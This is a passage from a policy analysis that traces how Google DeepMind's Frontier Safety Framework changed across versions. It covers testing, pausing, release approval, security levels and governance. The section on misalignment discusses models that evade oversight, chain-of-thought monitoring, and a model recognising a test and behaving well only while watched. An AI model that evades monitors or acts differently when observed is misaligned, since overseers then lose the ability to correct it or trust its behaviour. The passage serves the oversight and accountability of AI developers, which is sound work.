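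A strict rule can also be too demanding to follow. Mowshowitz cited outside estimates that OpenAI's twofold rule could require four to eight rounds of tests during GPT-5's training, with a pause for each. He doubted that OpenAI would do even four. People who rely on a testing rule are better served by a looser one that the company follows than by a strict one that it ignores.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concludes that this kind of discretion across the industry may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, but that it limits what outsiders can assess before a risk materialises.

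These are better reasons to add judgment to a fixed rule than to abandon it. Google could have promised to test its most capable model, released or not, at least every six months, and sooner if its abilities jumped. It could have allowed exceptions and published the reasons for them. When such a rule was foolish, Google would run an unnecessary round of tests. Without a fixed rule, Google might not notice that a model had reached a CCL until it prepared the model for release.

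Zhu found that the companies in his study repeatedly removed figures when they revised their commitments about triggers and thresholds. One of his examples is Google's threshold for AI research, which in version 2.0 described progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. In version 3.0, Google compared progress only with "historical rates". The testing interval is a further case of the same pattern, which Zhu did not cover because he did not trace the changes between versions 1.0 and 2.0.

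The current clause is better than the original in version 1.0 for addressing misuse by customers. Customers cannot misuse a model through Google's products before its release, and a firm statement that Google tests each new model before release is more useful than an aim to test at intervals that might not coincide with a release. The original was better for addressing theft of the weights and harm from models that Google uses internally because, despite its weak verb, it covered the months before release. It was also better for models that improve a great deal through fine-tuning after release, since Google would have aimed to test them every three months without first having to decide that the improvement mattered.

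## What does Google say it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold?

Once a model reaches an alert threshold, Google has to decide whether to keep developing it and whether to release it. The Framework has become weaker on development and stronger on release. Version 1.0 raised the possibility of pausing development, but the two latest versions do not mention pausing. Google's internal release review, which used to cover full public launches, now covers every external release of a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), as well as some uses inside the company.

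### The clause on stopping

Google wrote in version 1.0 that if an alert came before suitable mitigations were ready, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early warning evaluations. Google could therefore have done what it said without pausing deployment or development.

The alternative is less of a loophole than it sounds. A crude test can set off an alert too soon. If the hacking model reached the alert threshold, a finer test might show that it was still far from the cyber CCL, in which case a pause would have achieved nothing. Whichever option Google chose, its aim was to ensure that no model would reach a CCL without appropriate security, and that Google would not deploy a model at a CCL without appropriate deployment mitigations.

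Mowshowitz, reviewing the text in June 2024, read it as a promise to halt development and deployment if a model reached a CCL before the mitigations were in place. The wording doesn't go that far, because it offers an alternative to pausing, and "deployment or development" would let Google pause one and continue the other. For releases, though, his reading fits the purpose of the clause. More precise tests can't make a model at a CCL safe to release, so Google would have to hold it back to get the result it described. For development, the clause was meant to stop a model from reaching a CCL without proper security, but Google didn't say what it would do with a model that had already reached one.

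The trigger was also unclear. It depended on whether mitigations "at appropriate levels" were ready, but Google had not yet decided which levels were appropriate for which CCLs and listed that as future work. Stein-Perlman, in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* (2024), argued that the text was too imprecise for Google to commit to because it didn't tie particular mitigations to particular test results. A DeepMind employee replied that the company preferred to try the Framework for a while and fix any problems, and added that DeepMind was already testing for dangerous capabilities "even without official FSF commitments". So at least one employee did not regard version 1.0 as a set of commitments.

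In version 2.0, Google wrote that the response plan "may involve" putting deployment or further development on hold. This wording doesn't require a pause, so Google could not break the new clause, whereas it could have broken the original by neither pausing nor adding protocols. The trigger became more subjective too, because Google would consider a pause only if it assessed that the readily available mitigations might not be sufficient. Google also removed the two results that the original clause was supposed to ensure.

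Yet Google described the pause more carefully than before. A pause would last "until adequate mitigations can be applied", whereas version 1.0 gave no end point. In version 1.0, Google had also presented extra tests as an alternative to pausing for any model that set off an alert. It now mentioned them only for models "quite distant from a CCL".

In version 3.0, Google deleted the sentence about a pause and kept the one about extra tests for models far from a CCL. Flynn and colleagues did not mention the deletion in the blog post that introduced the new version. In version 3.1, Google replaced the extra tests with the option of resetting the alert threshold when a model is far from a CCL. Google does not say in the current text whether it would stop development if an alert turned out to be real.

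There is a case for dropping the sentence. Outsiders couldn't rely on a clause that said "may", so they lost little more than an acknowledgement that pausing was an option. Halting all development could also do harm, because Google might need further development to fix the problem, such as training the model to refuse requests for cyber attacks. This argument is strongest for misuse by customers, who can't reach an unreleased model. It is much weaker for theft of the weights, and for models that could speed up AI research or evade oversight, because those dangers can begin before release.

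Readers now have to infer whether Google would ever pause development. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 list conditions under which a model's risk is acceptable "for further development or deployment", which implies that a model that fails them should not be developed further or deployed. But Google adds that the condition on deployment mitigations does not apply to further development. Only the security condition could therefore block further training, and Google doesn't say it would stop training a model that failed it.

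In Seoul, Google promised to stop development or deployment if no mitigations were sufficient, and agreed to set out the process it intends to follow. Both commitments still stand, but the current Framework contains no such process for development.

### Which releases need approval

Under Google's rule, a model that has reached a CCL can't be released until an internal body approves it, which works much like a pause on release.

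The rule grew out of a graded list of deployment safeguards in version 1.0. At one tier, Google would release a model only after showing that the safeguards met a robustness target. But Google called the list illustrative and didn't assign its tiers to CCLs. Version 2.0 replaced the tiers with a single process for every misuse CCL, and Google has widened that process twice since.

| Version | What needs approval | Who approves | What they have to find |
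|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | "General availability" releases of a model at a misuse CCL | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | The safety case for each CCL is adequate |
| 3.0 | All external releases of a model at a misuse or AI research CCL, and large-scale internal deployments at an AI research CCL | "The appropriate governance function" | The safety case for each CCL is adequate |
| 3.1 | All external releases of a model at a CCL or TCL, and high-risk internal deployments at an AI research CCL or the stealth TCL | "The appropriate governance function" | The remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety case if the model is at a CCL |

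All three versions of the framework use the phrase "only after", which rules out a release without approval. The wording is equally firm in Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the blog post that introduced version 2.0, where a release goes ahead "only if it is approved".

The weakness of version 2.0 was its definition of a release. General availability meant public deployments intended for production use, without significant restrictions on who could use the model or for what. Google could therefore have offered the hacking model to a thousand selected companies without an approved safety case, and arguably to everyone as an experimental preview, since a preview is not intended for production use.

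Google closed this gap in version 3.0 by writing "external deployments" instead. For example, in September 2026, Google restricted access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, rather than releasing it to the general public, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. If the model had reached a CCL, this restricted release would have needed approval under versions 3.0 and 3.1, but not under version 2.0.

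The other gap was Google's own use of its models. In May 2024, Stein-Perlman complained that version 1.0 didn't specify whether "deployment" included internal deployment, even though much of the risk might come from a company using its models to develop AI. A senior DeepMind employee answered that the word meant external deployment unless otherwise stated, and agreed that the CCLs on AI research would require thought about internal use. Google extended the release review to internal use sixteen months later, in version 3.0, but only for models that had reached an AI research CCL. Flynn and colleagues explained that such models carry a risk of misalignment as well as misuse, and that companies will probably build them into how they develop and deploy AI.

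In version 3.0, Google limited the internal review to "large scale" deployments without defining the term. In version 3.1, it changed "large scale" to "high-risk" and defined that as internal use that could enable severe threat scenarios. Its two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research.

The new wording covers internal deployments based on their risk rather than their scale. It would include five engineers using a model to rewrite the access controls on Google's weights, but probably not a model that summarised meetings for every employee. Risk is a better target than scale because the harm a model can do inside a company depends more on what it has access to than on how many people use it. The examples in the new wording also help outsiders argue that a particular use should count. However, Google decides which uses have the potential for severe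 harm, and outsiders rarely see how its staff use its models.

For the misuse CCLs, internal use does not need approval. In version 3.1, Google says this is because baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions already deal with the risk of its own staff misusing a model. If the hacking model had reached only the cyber CCL, staff could therefore use it before anyone had approved its safety case.

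Version 3.1 also extended the review to models at a TCL. Under version 3.0, Google automatically deemed a model acceptable if it had reached no CCL, even if it could help with a significant but not severe chemical attack. Now someone at Google has to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable before the company releases such a model externally.

### When is a risk acceptable?

In version 2.0, a safety case only had to be "adequate" for approval. Google set out fuller conditions in version 3.0, where it deemed the risk of a model at a CCL acceptable "if, for example", deployment mitigations had reduced the risk enough and the weights were secure enough. These conditions were only examples, so Google could have accepted a model on some other ground, such as its benefits to medical research, and still have followed the text.

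In version 3.1, Google deleted "for example" and left a plain "if". Strictly speaking, "if" allows for other grounds, while "only if" would rule them out. A college that admits students "if they pass the exam" might admit others too, but most applicants would conclude that they had to pass. Google supports the same reading of its conditions by calling the condition on deployment mitigations "required" for external deployment. Version 3.0 also used "required", but there the word was hard to reconcile with "for example".

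Google also made the condition on deployment mitigations less circular. In version 3.0, it would judge whether the risk was at an "appropriate level" partly by whether mitigations had reduced it to an "acceptable level". In version 3.1, it would instead consider how effective the mitigations are. Testers can measure some of that, for instance by counting how often the hacking model refuses a dangerous request or how often a jailbreak works.

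Google doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, such as a maximum probability of a major attack. METR's *Common Elements* (2025) notes that there is no consensus or clear framework for deciding what counts as an "acceptable level". Google writes only that mitigations should be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Two committees could both follow the Framework, read the same evidence on the hacking model, and reach opposite decisions about releasing it.

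One tier of safeguards in version 1.0 had a goal that would have been easier to check, which was to keep the number of incidents "below a prespecified amount". Google dropped that phrase when it replaced the tiers. A figure would have been hard to set, since nobody can reliably estimate how many attacks a new model will cause. A company could also choose a figure high enough to be sure of staying below it. But if Google had published even a rough figure before a release, outsiders could have compared it with the incidents that followed.

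In version 3.0, Google also added a comparison with other companies' models to the factors it may weigh before a release. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. Version 2.0 used a similar comparison only for security levels. In version 3.0, the comparison appears in the list of factors for misuse but not in the list for AI research, though both lists are open-ended.

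The reasoning is sound within limits, but its conclusion can become false when a rival improves its safeguards. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 serious cyber attacks a year without any such model, and a rival's poorly guarded model raises the number to 120. Google's model, with similar abilities and slightly better safeguards, might raise it only to 121, because most attackers already have what they need. If the rival then fixes its safeguards and some of its users switch to Google's model, that unchanged model might account for 10 or 15 attacks a year.

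Two companies can each use this reasoning to justify weak safeguards by pointing to the other's, so neither has to improve first. Google doesn't say how much the comparison can count, or whether it could justify releasing a model whose safeguards would otherwise be inadequate.

### After the release

A safety case can go out of date for other reasons too, such as the discovery of a new jailbreak. In version 2.0, Google promised that the safety case "will be updated" through revised threat models and red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. In version 3.0, it wrote that safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release. Version 3.1 drops "if deemed necessary" and mentions incidents as a source of information, but it keeps the word "may".

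If someone published a jailbreak for the hacking model six weeks after its release, version 2.0 would have required Google to update the safety case at some point, whereas the current text makes the update optional. The change removed a real commitment, but one that was nearly impossible for outsiders to check, because it had no deadline and they would have needed to see the safety case to know whether Google had revised it.

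Google added a smaller commitment in its place. Since version 3.0, material updates to a safety case "will be submitted" to the governance function for review. This duty begins only once someone has decided to make a material update. In version 2.0, Google also provided for a review after deployment, but didn't say that a governance body would carry it out.

In version 3.0, Google also cut its earlier advice that mitigations "should be reviewed periodically" in light of misuse incidents, continued testing and changes in the threat. In version 3.1, Google writes that it strives to learn from its monitoring after release, using a verb of effort much like "endeavor" in a treaty.

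In version 2.0, a safety case had to show that severe risks were "minimised to an appropriate level". In version 3.0, Google changed "minimised" to "reduced", which affects the tone of the passage more than Google's duties. "Minimised" suggests making a risk as small as possible, but "to an appropriate level" already allowed Google to stop short of that.

The other word is "reliably". In version 3.0, Google said it believed its process would let it "reliably prevent" models with unacceptable risks from being deployed, and in version 3.1 it wrote only "prevent". Both sentences express Google's confidence in its process, but the newer one expresses slightly less, which may be more accurate because the process rests on young science and subjective judgment.

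### Who decides?

Version 1.0 names nobody who would approve a response plan or a release. In version 2.0, Google wrote that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response plan whenever a model reached an alert threshold. It named three:

- the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council
- the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council
- the Google Trust & Compliance Council

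Google introduced the list with "such as" and used "and/or" within it, so it could choose any of the three bodies or a different one. It gave a specific duty only to the AGI Safety Council, which would periodically review how Google implemented the Framework. For releases, it referred only to "the appropriate corporate governance body".

Still, the names had some value, because a journalist or a regulator could have asked the AGI Safety Council whether it had carried out its review, and could have questioned Google if it had dissolved the council. Version 3.0 removed all three names and changed the approving "body" to a "function", which in a company can mean a committee, a department or a single manager.

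Google's more important cut in the same version was the promise that a governance body would approve response plans. A model sets off an alert before it reaches a CCL, so under version 2.0 the body would have had to approve Google's plan for the model early. Under version 3.0, Google didn't promise to send any decision about a particular model to the governance function until the model had reached a CCL and Google wanted to release it or deploy it internally at large scale. If the hacking model set off the alert but fell just short of the cyber CCL, the Framework would not require any approval for its release. The same is true under version 3.1, because cyber has no TCL.

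Google added a three-sentence section on governance in version 3.1. In it, Google describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. The GovAI post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the section doesn't identify the decision-makers, including anyone who can stop a release, or explain how staff escalate concerns and settle disagreements. An outsider would need those details to show that Google had skipped a step.

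The gap matters when Google reorganises. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a news item on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks were to leave DeepMind in September 2026 and join the Google division that handles public policy and government relations. Their work covers chemical, biological and nuclear threats, so it probably feeds into decisions under the Framework. The move might distance them from the people who build the models, or bring them closer to colleagues who defend the company's interests. Readers of version 3.1 can't tell whether it affects who approves a release.

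### The wording on misalignment

Google's wording on models that might undermine human control became looser in version 3.0 and then firmer in version 3.1. Version 1.0 left the subject to future work. A DeepMind employee told Stein-Perlman in reply that the company had started with deliberate misuse because it seemed likely to appear first.

In version 2.0, Google set two CCLs for what it called deceptive alignment. A model would reach the first if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that Google couldn't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google said it believed that automated monitoring of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, "is an effective mitigation" at that level. A model would reach the second if it could pose the same danger even under such monitoring. Google offered no mitigation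 for the second level and described the problem as a subject of active research. Google DeepMind said in its blog post that it did not expect monitoring to remain sufficient in the long term.

In version 2.0, Google also wrote that AI developers "should" make a safety case showing that the risk was low enough "even if the model were trying" to undermine human control. This was advice to the industry rather than a promise from Google. Developers could argue that the model was incapable of undermining control, or that monitoring would catch it. To support the second argument, they would run a control evaluation, in which a red team tests whether the safeguards work.

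Google removed most of this in version 3.0, including the advice on safety cases and control evaluations. Monitoring became "one possible mitigation" that "may be applied" in some internal deployments. Google called the whole part on misalignment "illustrative only" and set no conditions for acceptable risk there. Under that part of the text, Google had no obligation to act if it found that a model met either misalignment CCL.

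The loss was smaller than it looks, because Google moved some of the subject elsewhere in the same version. It added misalignment to the factors to be considered in a safety case for an AI research CCL, and it listed alignment training among the possible safeguards. These passages were not illustrative, but they applied only to models that had already accelerated AI research substantially or could automate it. A model might learn to evade oversight well before reaching either point.

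In version 3.1, Google turned the first misalignment threshold into the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches it, Google says "we will carry out periodic residual risk assessments", which "will also account for" high-risk internal deployments. If an assessment shows that the risk from internal use is unacceptable without further safeguards, such as chain-of-thought monitoring, Google will apply them. External releases and high-risk internal deployments also need approval.

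Google can be held to more here than under any earlier version. If it found a model at the TCL and never assessed the model's misalignment risk, it would clearly have broken its commitment. Outsiders can also examine Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, though one report cannot show whether Google repeats the assessments periodically.

It is harder to check whether a model has reached the threshold. The GovAI post calls the definition notably vague because it isn't clear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. The post also considers this arguably the most important TCL to get right. The definition is strict in one respect, because a model meets it if Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. Doubt should therefore count in favour of applying the safeguards.

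Google also relaxed version 2.0 in two ways. It removed the threshold for models that can evade monitoring of their reasoning, and the AI research CCLs now serve as the higher levels of risk. Google can also accept a model at the TCL if it assesses that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" (tendencies, as opposed to abilities) needed to cause significant harm. Google may therefore rely on a model's apparent lack of harmful tendencies, which the safety case described in version 2.0 would not have allowed.

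It is reasonable to consider whether a model tends to deceive, since a capable model without that tendency is less dangerous than one with it. But a model reaches this threshold partly because it can work out details of its situation and get around oversight. Such a model might recognise a test and behave well until it ends, which makes good behaviour weaker evidence when Google would most want to rely on it.

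### The changes clause by clause

The directions in this table describe the wording alone. "Firmer" means that Google promised more or left itself fewer ways out.

| Clause | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing after an alert | Looser in 2.0, removed in 3.0 | "Would put on hold", with an alternative, became "may involve", and then Google deleted the sentence |
| External releases that need approval | Firmer in 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1 | Google first required approval for general availability, then for all external releases at a CCL, then for those at a TCL too |
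| Internal deployments that need approval | Firmer in 3.0, mostly firmer in 3.1 | Google added large-scale deployments at an AI research CCL, then replaced "large scale" with "high-risk" and defined it |
| Conditions for acceptable risk | Firmer in 3.1 | "If, for example" became "if", though Google still decides what is acceptable |
| Comparison with rivals' models | Looser in 3.0 | Google gained another ground for approving a release |
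| Updating safety cases | Looser in 3.0, about the same in 3.1 | "Will be updated" became "may be updated", partly offset by review of material updates |
| Confidence in the process | Slightly weaker in 3.1, with no change in duties | "Reliably prevent" became "prevent" in a statement of belief |
| Approval of response plans | Firmer in 2.0, removed in 3.0 | Google promised approval by governance bodies, then dropped the promise |
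| Naming of decision-makers | Firmer in 2.0, looser in 3.0, about the same in 3.1 | Google named three councils, then removed the names, and the new governance section doesn't identify who decides |
| Misalignment | Looser in 3.0, mostly firmer in 3.1 | "An effective mitigation" gave way to "illustrative only", then to "we will carry out" assessments, though Google may now rely on a model's propensities |

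## What changed when security levels became recommendations?

A release review can't stop anyone from stealing a model's weights, so preventing theft depends on how well Google guards them. In version 1.0, Google promised "appropriate" security without specifying a level. In version 2.0, it named levels, but as recommendations to the whole industry. Since version 3.0, the recommended level has been a factor in Google's decisions about its own models, though Google can accept a lower level if it judges its security adequate.

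### Five levels and no thresholds

Google set out five levels of protection in version 1.0. It compared four of them with RAND's scale, on which higher levels are meant to stop more capable attackers.

| Google's level | Protection | Rough RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Industry-standard controls, such as multi-factor authentication | None given |
| 1 | Limited access to the most valuable models, with development models kept apart from those in service | 3 |
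| 2 | Nobody outside the core research team can access the weights alone, except for business need | 3 to 4 |
| 3 | Developers who can access the weights alone must use hardened, closely logged machines | 4 |
| 4 | People generally can't access the weights at all | 5 |

Google wrote that the security levels "may be applied" to model weights but did not yet tie them to the CCLs. It said "we will develop mitigation plans" as it came to understand the risks better. Until then, readers couldn't tell whether a model that reached a cyber CCL would get level 1 or level 4.

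Other sentences in version 1.0 were firmer and were about Google's own models. Google wrote that it would "apply appropriate mitigations" to models that reached the evaluation thresholds, and the clause on pausing was meant to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security. But Google would decide what was appropriate, so an outsider could have shown a breach only in an extreme case, such as a model at a CCL with hardly any protection.

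### A level for each threshold

Less than nine months later, in version 2.0, Google replaced its own security scale with RAND's, which it has used in most of its recommendations since.

| What the model can do | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons (CCL) | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Help with or automate cyber attacks (CCL) | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Manipulate people on a large scale (CCL) | No such CCL | 2 | 2+ |
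| Speed up AI research substantially (CCL) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Automate AI research (CCL) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Evade basic oversight (CCL, then TCL in 3.1) | None | None | None |

*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* had criticized Google for not tying particular mitigations to particular test results. Google addressed this for security by linking each CCL to a security level, but it worded the link as advice. It wrote "We recommend a security level" for each CCL, meaning the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply".

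The recommended levels were more specific than anything on security in version 1.0, because RAND's level 2 has a published definition and "appropriate" does not. They were also less binding, because Google was now describing what the field should do instead of what Google would do. In the terms that Abbott and colleagues use for treaties, the wording became more precise but carried less obligation. Google could have put a promise above the same table, such as "we will protect the weights of any model at this CCL to at least level 2".

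Google is part of the field, so its advice applies to Google too, but it wrote only that its own overall security posture "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels. "Commonly" allows for exceptions, and "may" makes even that uncertain. Google DeepMind was more cautious in its blog post, writing only that "some aspects" of its security practices might exceed those levels.

The levels are also less exact than their numbering makes them look. Google recommended security "generally aligned with" a RAND level, meaning RAND's principles and not the specific measures it lists. Google had a fair reason, since RAND warns that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. But auditors are more likely to disagree about whether a company has followed a principle than about whether it has installed a particular control.

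Stein-Perlman complained that the security levels in version 2.0 were too low and called the document "not very commitment-y". Mowshowitz argued that Google should have at least level 2 for every model worth deploying and at least level 3 for a model at any CCL. He also noted that Google had likened level 1 on its old scale to RAND's level 3. The comparison is rough because version 1.0 cited an earlier RAND working paper. Taken at face value, though, it means that the security Google recommended in version 2.0 for a model that could help with a biological attack was weaker than level 1 in version 1.0, the first step above the status quo.

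Google's main argument for level 2 was that stricter security slows innovation. It added that cyber defences may improve as models do, and that the poorly resourced people who would gain most from help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. The last point overlooks the possibility that a skilled group could steal the weights and publish them for such people to use. Google warned in the same table that a leak could be highly damaging.

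### The condition on other companies

In the introduction to version 2.0, Google wrote that its adoption of the Framework's protocols "may depend on" whether organisations across the field adopt similar ones. Version 1.0 had no such condition.

The condition applied to all the protocols, including testing and the release review. If its rivals hadn't tested their models, Google could have stopped testing its own and cited this sentence. Google didn't specify how many companies had to act or how similar their protocols had to be, and it didn't promise to tell anyone if it relied on the condition. METR counted eleven company policies that cover the security of model weights, but readers couldn't tell whether eleven was enough to meet it.

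A commenter on Mowshowitz's February 2025 review objected that the condition didn't fit the Seoul commitments. The commenter asked, somewhat sarcastically, whether those commitments let companies abandon their promises if others were doing worse. If they didn't, the commenter doubted that a policy with such a disclaimer could fulfil them. The commenter thought the policy might instead be a non-binding statement of plans, which would have been acceptable if Google had labelled it as one.

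The objection is right about the wording. In Seoul, Google agreed to explain how it would keep risks within its thresholds and to stop if it couldn't, and neither promise depends on what its rivals do. In its blog post, Google DeepMind called the Seoul commitments an important step and said it hoped the updated Framework would contribute to further progress, but it didn't mention the condition.

Google could cite the Seoul text, which lets companies change their approach, but the condition in version 2.0 didn't require the openness and reasons called for there. A better defence is that Google had only reserved the option of waiting for its rivals. In the same blog post, Google DeepMind wrote that it had already implemented the Framework in its processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0, so it evidently hadn't waited for every rival to act.

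Google also argued for the condition itself. Its blog post describes security as a "collective-action problem", in which one company's precautions are worth much less if the others don't take them. Mowshowitz welcomed this argument in the same review that drew the objection. He compared it to a stag hunt, a game-theory problem in which the hunters catch the stag only if they all cooperate. He wrote that being harder to steal from than other companies is no use if thieves then take another company's model.

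A simple calculation shows how far the argument goes. Suppose four companies have equally dangerous models, and each company has a 20% chance of losing its weights to thieves in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get at least one model is:

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

If Google alone improves its security enough to cut its own risk to 2%, the chance falls only a little:

1 − 0.98 × 0.8³ ≈ 50%

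If all four companies do the same, it falls much further:

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 8%

Acting alone, Google lowers the overall risk by about 9 percentage points. If the other three have already acted, the same effort lowers it by about 17 points, from 25% to 8%. Google's security reduces risk nearly twice as much when its rivals match it, but the reduction is still substantial when they don't. It would be smaller if thieves who failed at Google moved on to the next company, and larger if Google's model were well ahead of the others, because thieves couldn't get a comparable one elsewhere.

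This is a good reason for Google to press other companies to improve their security, but a weaker reason to make its own security depend on theirs, because each company could then wait for the others to act. It hardly applies to testing, since Google learns what its model can do by testing it, whether or not its rivals test theirs.

### What version 3.0 removed and what it kept

In version 3.0, Google deleted the condition and the statement that certain mitigations should be understood as "recommendations for the industry collectively". It also called the protocols its "approach" instead of its "recommended approach". These changes made the whole Framework firmer. They also addressed the commenter's objection, at least as it applied to the wording of the condition.

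The security levels, however, remained recommendations. Google still presented them as the minimum for the field and believed that they would be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applied them. For models that can automate AI research, it repeated that level 4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". "Must" is stronger than "recommend", but Google applied it to the field collectively, so no single company could break the requirement on its own.

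For the first time, the levels counted towards a decision about Google's own models. One of Google's new conditions for acceptable risk was that the security of the weights reached the recommended level. But the condition could also be met if Google "otherwise assess[ed]" that the security was adequate, for example because it matched or exceeded the protection of other models with similar capabilities or risks. Google could also proceed if it judged that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweighed the risks.

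Rivals' behaviour still mattered under version 3.0. Under version 2.0, Google might not adopt its protocols if other companies didn't adopt similar ones. Under version 3.0, it could accept weaker security if other models were no better protected. Google didn't specify which models it would compare against, so it could choose a poorly protected one. An outsider would need to know how well each company protects its weights to challenge that choice.

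Google made a similar change to its reasons for adjusting the recommended levels. In version 2.0, Google might adjust a level if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.0, Google compared the model with publicly available models that had weaker security.

Suppose a rival has released a model as capable as the hacking model, with weaker security, and criminals have used it in several serious attacks. Those attacks would be a reason to keep the recommended level under the example in version 2.0, but under the example in version 3.0 they don't matter, and the rival's weak security is a reason to lower the level. The newer example has some logic, because thieves gain little by stealing what they can get elsewhere. But under the older one, it at least mattered whether models with that ability had done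 harm.

### Security Level 2+

In version 3.1, Google raised the recommended level for all three misuse CCLs from 2 to "Security Level 2+", which is not on RAND's scale. Google wrote that it would "define and recommend" this level. It takes RAND's level 2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

These measures "may include, for example":

- teams dedicated to insider risk
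- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
- exercises that simulate attacks by well-resourced hackers
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

Because the list is introduced with both "may" and "for example", a company could adopt none of these measures and still claim to be at 2+ if it had others with the same purpose. RAND didn't define the level, so its report can't be used to decide whether such a claim is correct. But a company with no specific defence against its own staff would clearly fall short.

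Google raised the security level it recommends without promising to meet it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the change as a commitment to a higher standard, but still uses the verb "recommend". Google's description of level 3 now builds on level 2+ instead of level 2, so the advice for models that speed up AI research also became somewhat stricter, although the recommended level is still 3.

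The new level, 2+, doesn't quite fit Google's account of who might steal a model at the cyber CCL. In both 3.0 and 3.1, Google writes that such a model might interest well-resourced state actors, but that higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. Level 2+ is designed to protect against attackers outside government. Some of its measures would presumably also hinder state actors, but Google doesn't claim that 2+ would stop them.

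Google also broadened the purpose of its security measures in version 3.1 to cover unauthorised changes to the weights as well as theft. An employee who secretly altered a model could remove its safeguards without stealing a copy.

Google also added that "we implement state-of-the-art security mitigations" using its Secure AI Framework, a company-wide approach to protecting AI systems. This sentence describes Google's own conduct. If the present tense counts as a promise, it is the closest Google has come since version 1.0 to promising a standard of protection for its weights. But it doesn't mention a security level, and people can disagree about what is state of the art. ISO/IEC's rule against phrases like "of adequate strength" would also exclude "state-of-the-art".

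Google also gave itself more discretion over mitigations. It now writes that the specific mitigations "may be determined when a T/CCL is reached", because it can't always anticipate what future models will need. That is reasonable when threats change quickly, but readers may know the recommended level in advance without knowing what Google will do to reach it.

The other place is the condition for acceptable risk, where Google can now find its security adequate "based on mitigations already in place". The sentence also mentions matching the security of other models, but its grammar leaves the connection unclear. Google may mean that existing mitigations are enough if they match what protects similar models, which adds little to version 3.0. It may also mean that existing mitigations can be enough on their own, in which case Google could justify its current security by citing the measures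 it already has.

Deleting "for example" from the conditions for acceptable risk therefore constrained Google less on security than on deployment mitigations. Google can no longer rely so easily on grounds it hasn't listed, but one of the listed grounds is its own judgment that the security is adequate. This judgment matters even more for models at a TCL, because Google doesn't recommend a security level for them.

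### A model with too little security

Suppose the hacking model reaches the cyber CCL while its weights have only RAND level 1 security. Google keeps training the model and releases it after the governance function approves the safety case. A leaked audit later reveals the security level.

Google has not violated version 2.0 of the framework. It fell short of the level 2 security it recommended to the field, which is embarrassing, but it never promised to follow that recommendation or made training or release depend on it. Google did write that applying the mitigations would be central to "most" response plans, but this plan could be an exception. An outsider could show a breach only of a related promise, for instance if no governance body had approved the response plan.

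Under version 3.0, the low level of security is still not a breach in itself. The model fails the first test for acceptable security, so Google has to rely on another ground, such as a judgment that level 1 is adequate because a similar model is no better protected. The audit shows how well Google protected the weights, but not what Google concluded about their security. Even a memo in which Google's staff called the security inadequate might not prove a breach, because the conditions for acceptable security were only examples and Google could claim that it had accepted the risk for some other reason.

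Under version 3.1, the model is further below the recommended level, which is now 2+, but the audit alone still doesn't prove a breach. The memo would be much stronger evidence than under version 3.0. If Google had found the security inadequate, had no case for openly releasing the weights and went ahead anyway, it would have broken the text on any ordinary reading. It would also have broken the text if it had never assessed the security. Because the security condition also covers further development, the breach could have begun while Google was training the model, months before the release.

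If the audit had instead found plain level 2, Google would have met its recommendation under versions 2.0 and 3.0 and missed it under 3.1. A journalist could ask why Google's own model had less protection than Google recommends to everyone else. Google could answer that it had assessed the security as adequate, which would be enough under the current text.

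## Could an outsider show a breach in a real Gemini release?

An outsider could not have shown from the public evidence that Google broke the Framework when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think or Gemini 3 Pro in 2025. Critics had a better case that the Gemini 2.5 Pro release broke the commitments Google signed in Seoul. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026 under the stricter testing clause in version 3.1 of the Framework.

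| Release | Version in force | First release | First published results on dangerous capabilities | Wording that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 25 March 2025 | 28 April 2025 | "Regularly" |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 2.0 | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | "Has reached" |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | November 2025 | November 2025 | "At severe scale" |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3.1 | Announced 30 September 2026 | October 2026 | "Prior to" |

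### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and offered it to all its free users within days. It published no results from its safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had already run the tests and would publish a model card at the production launch, as TIME later reported.

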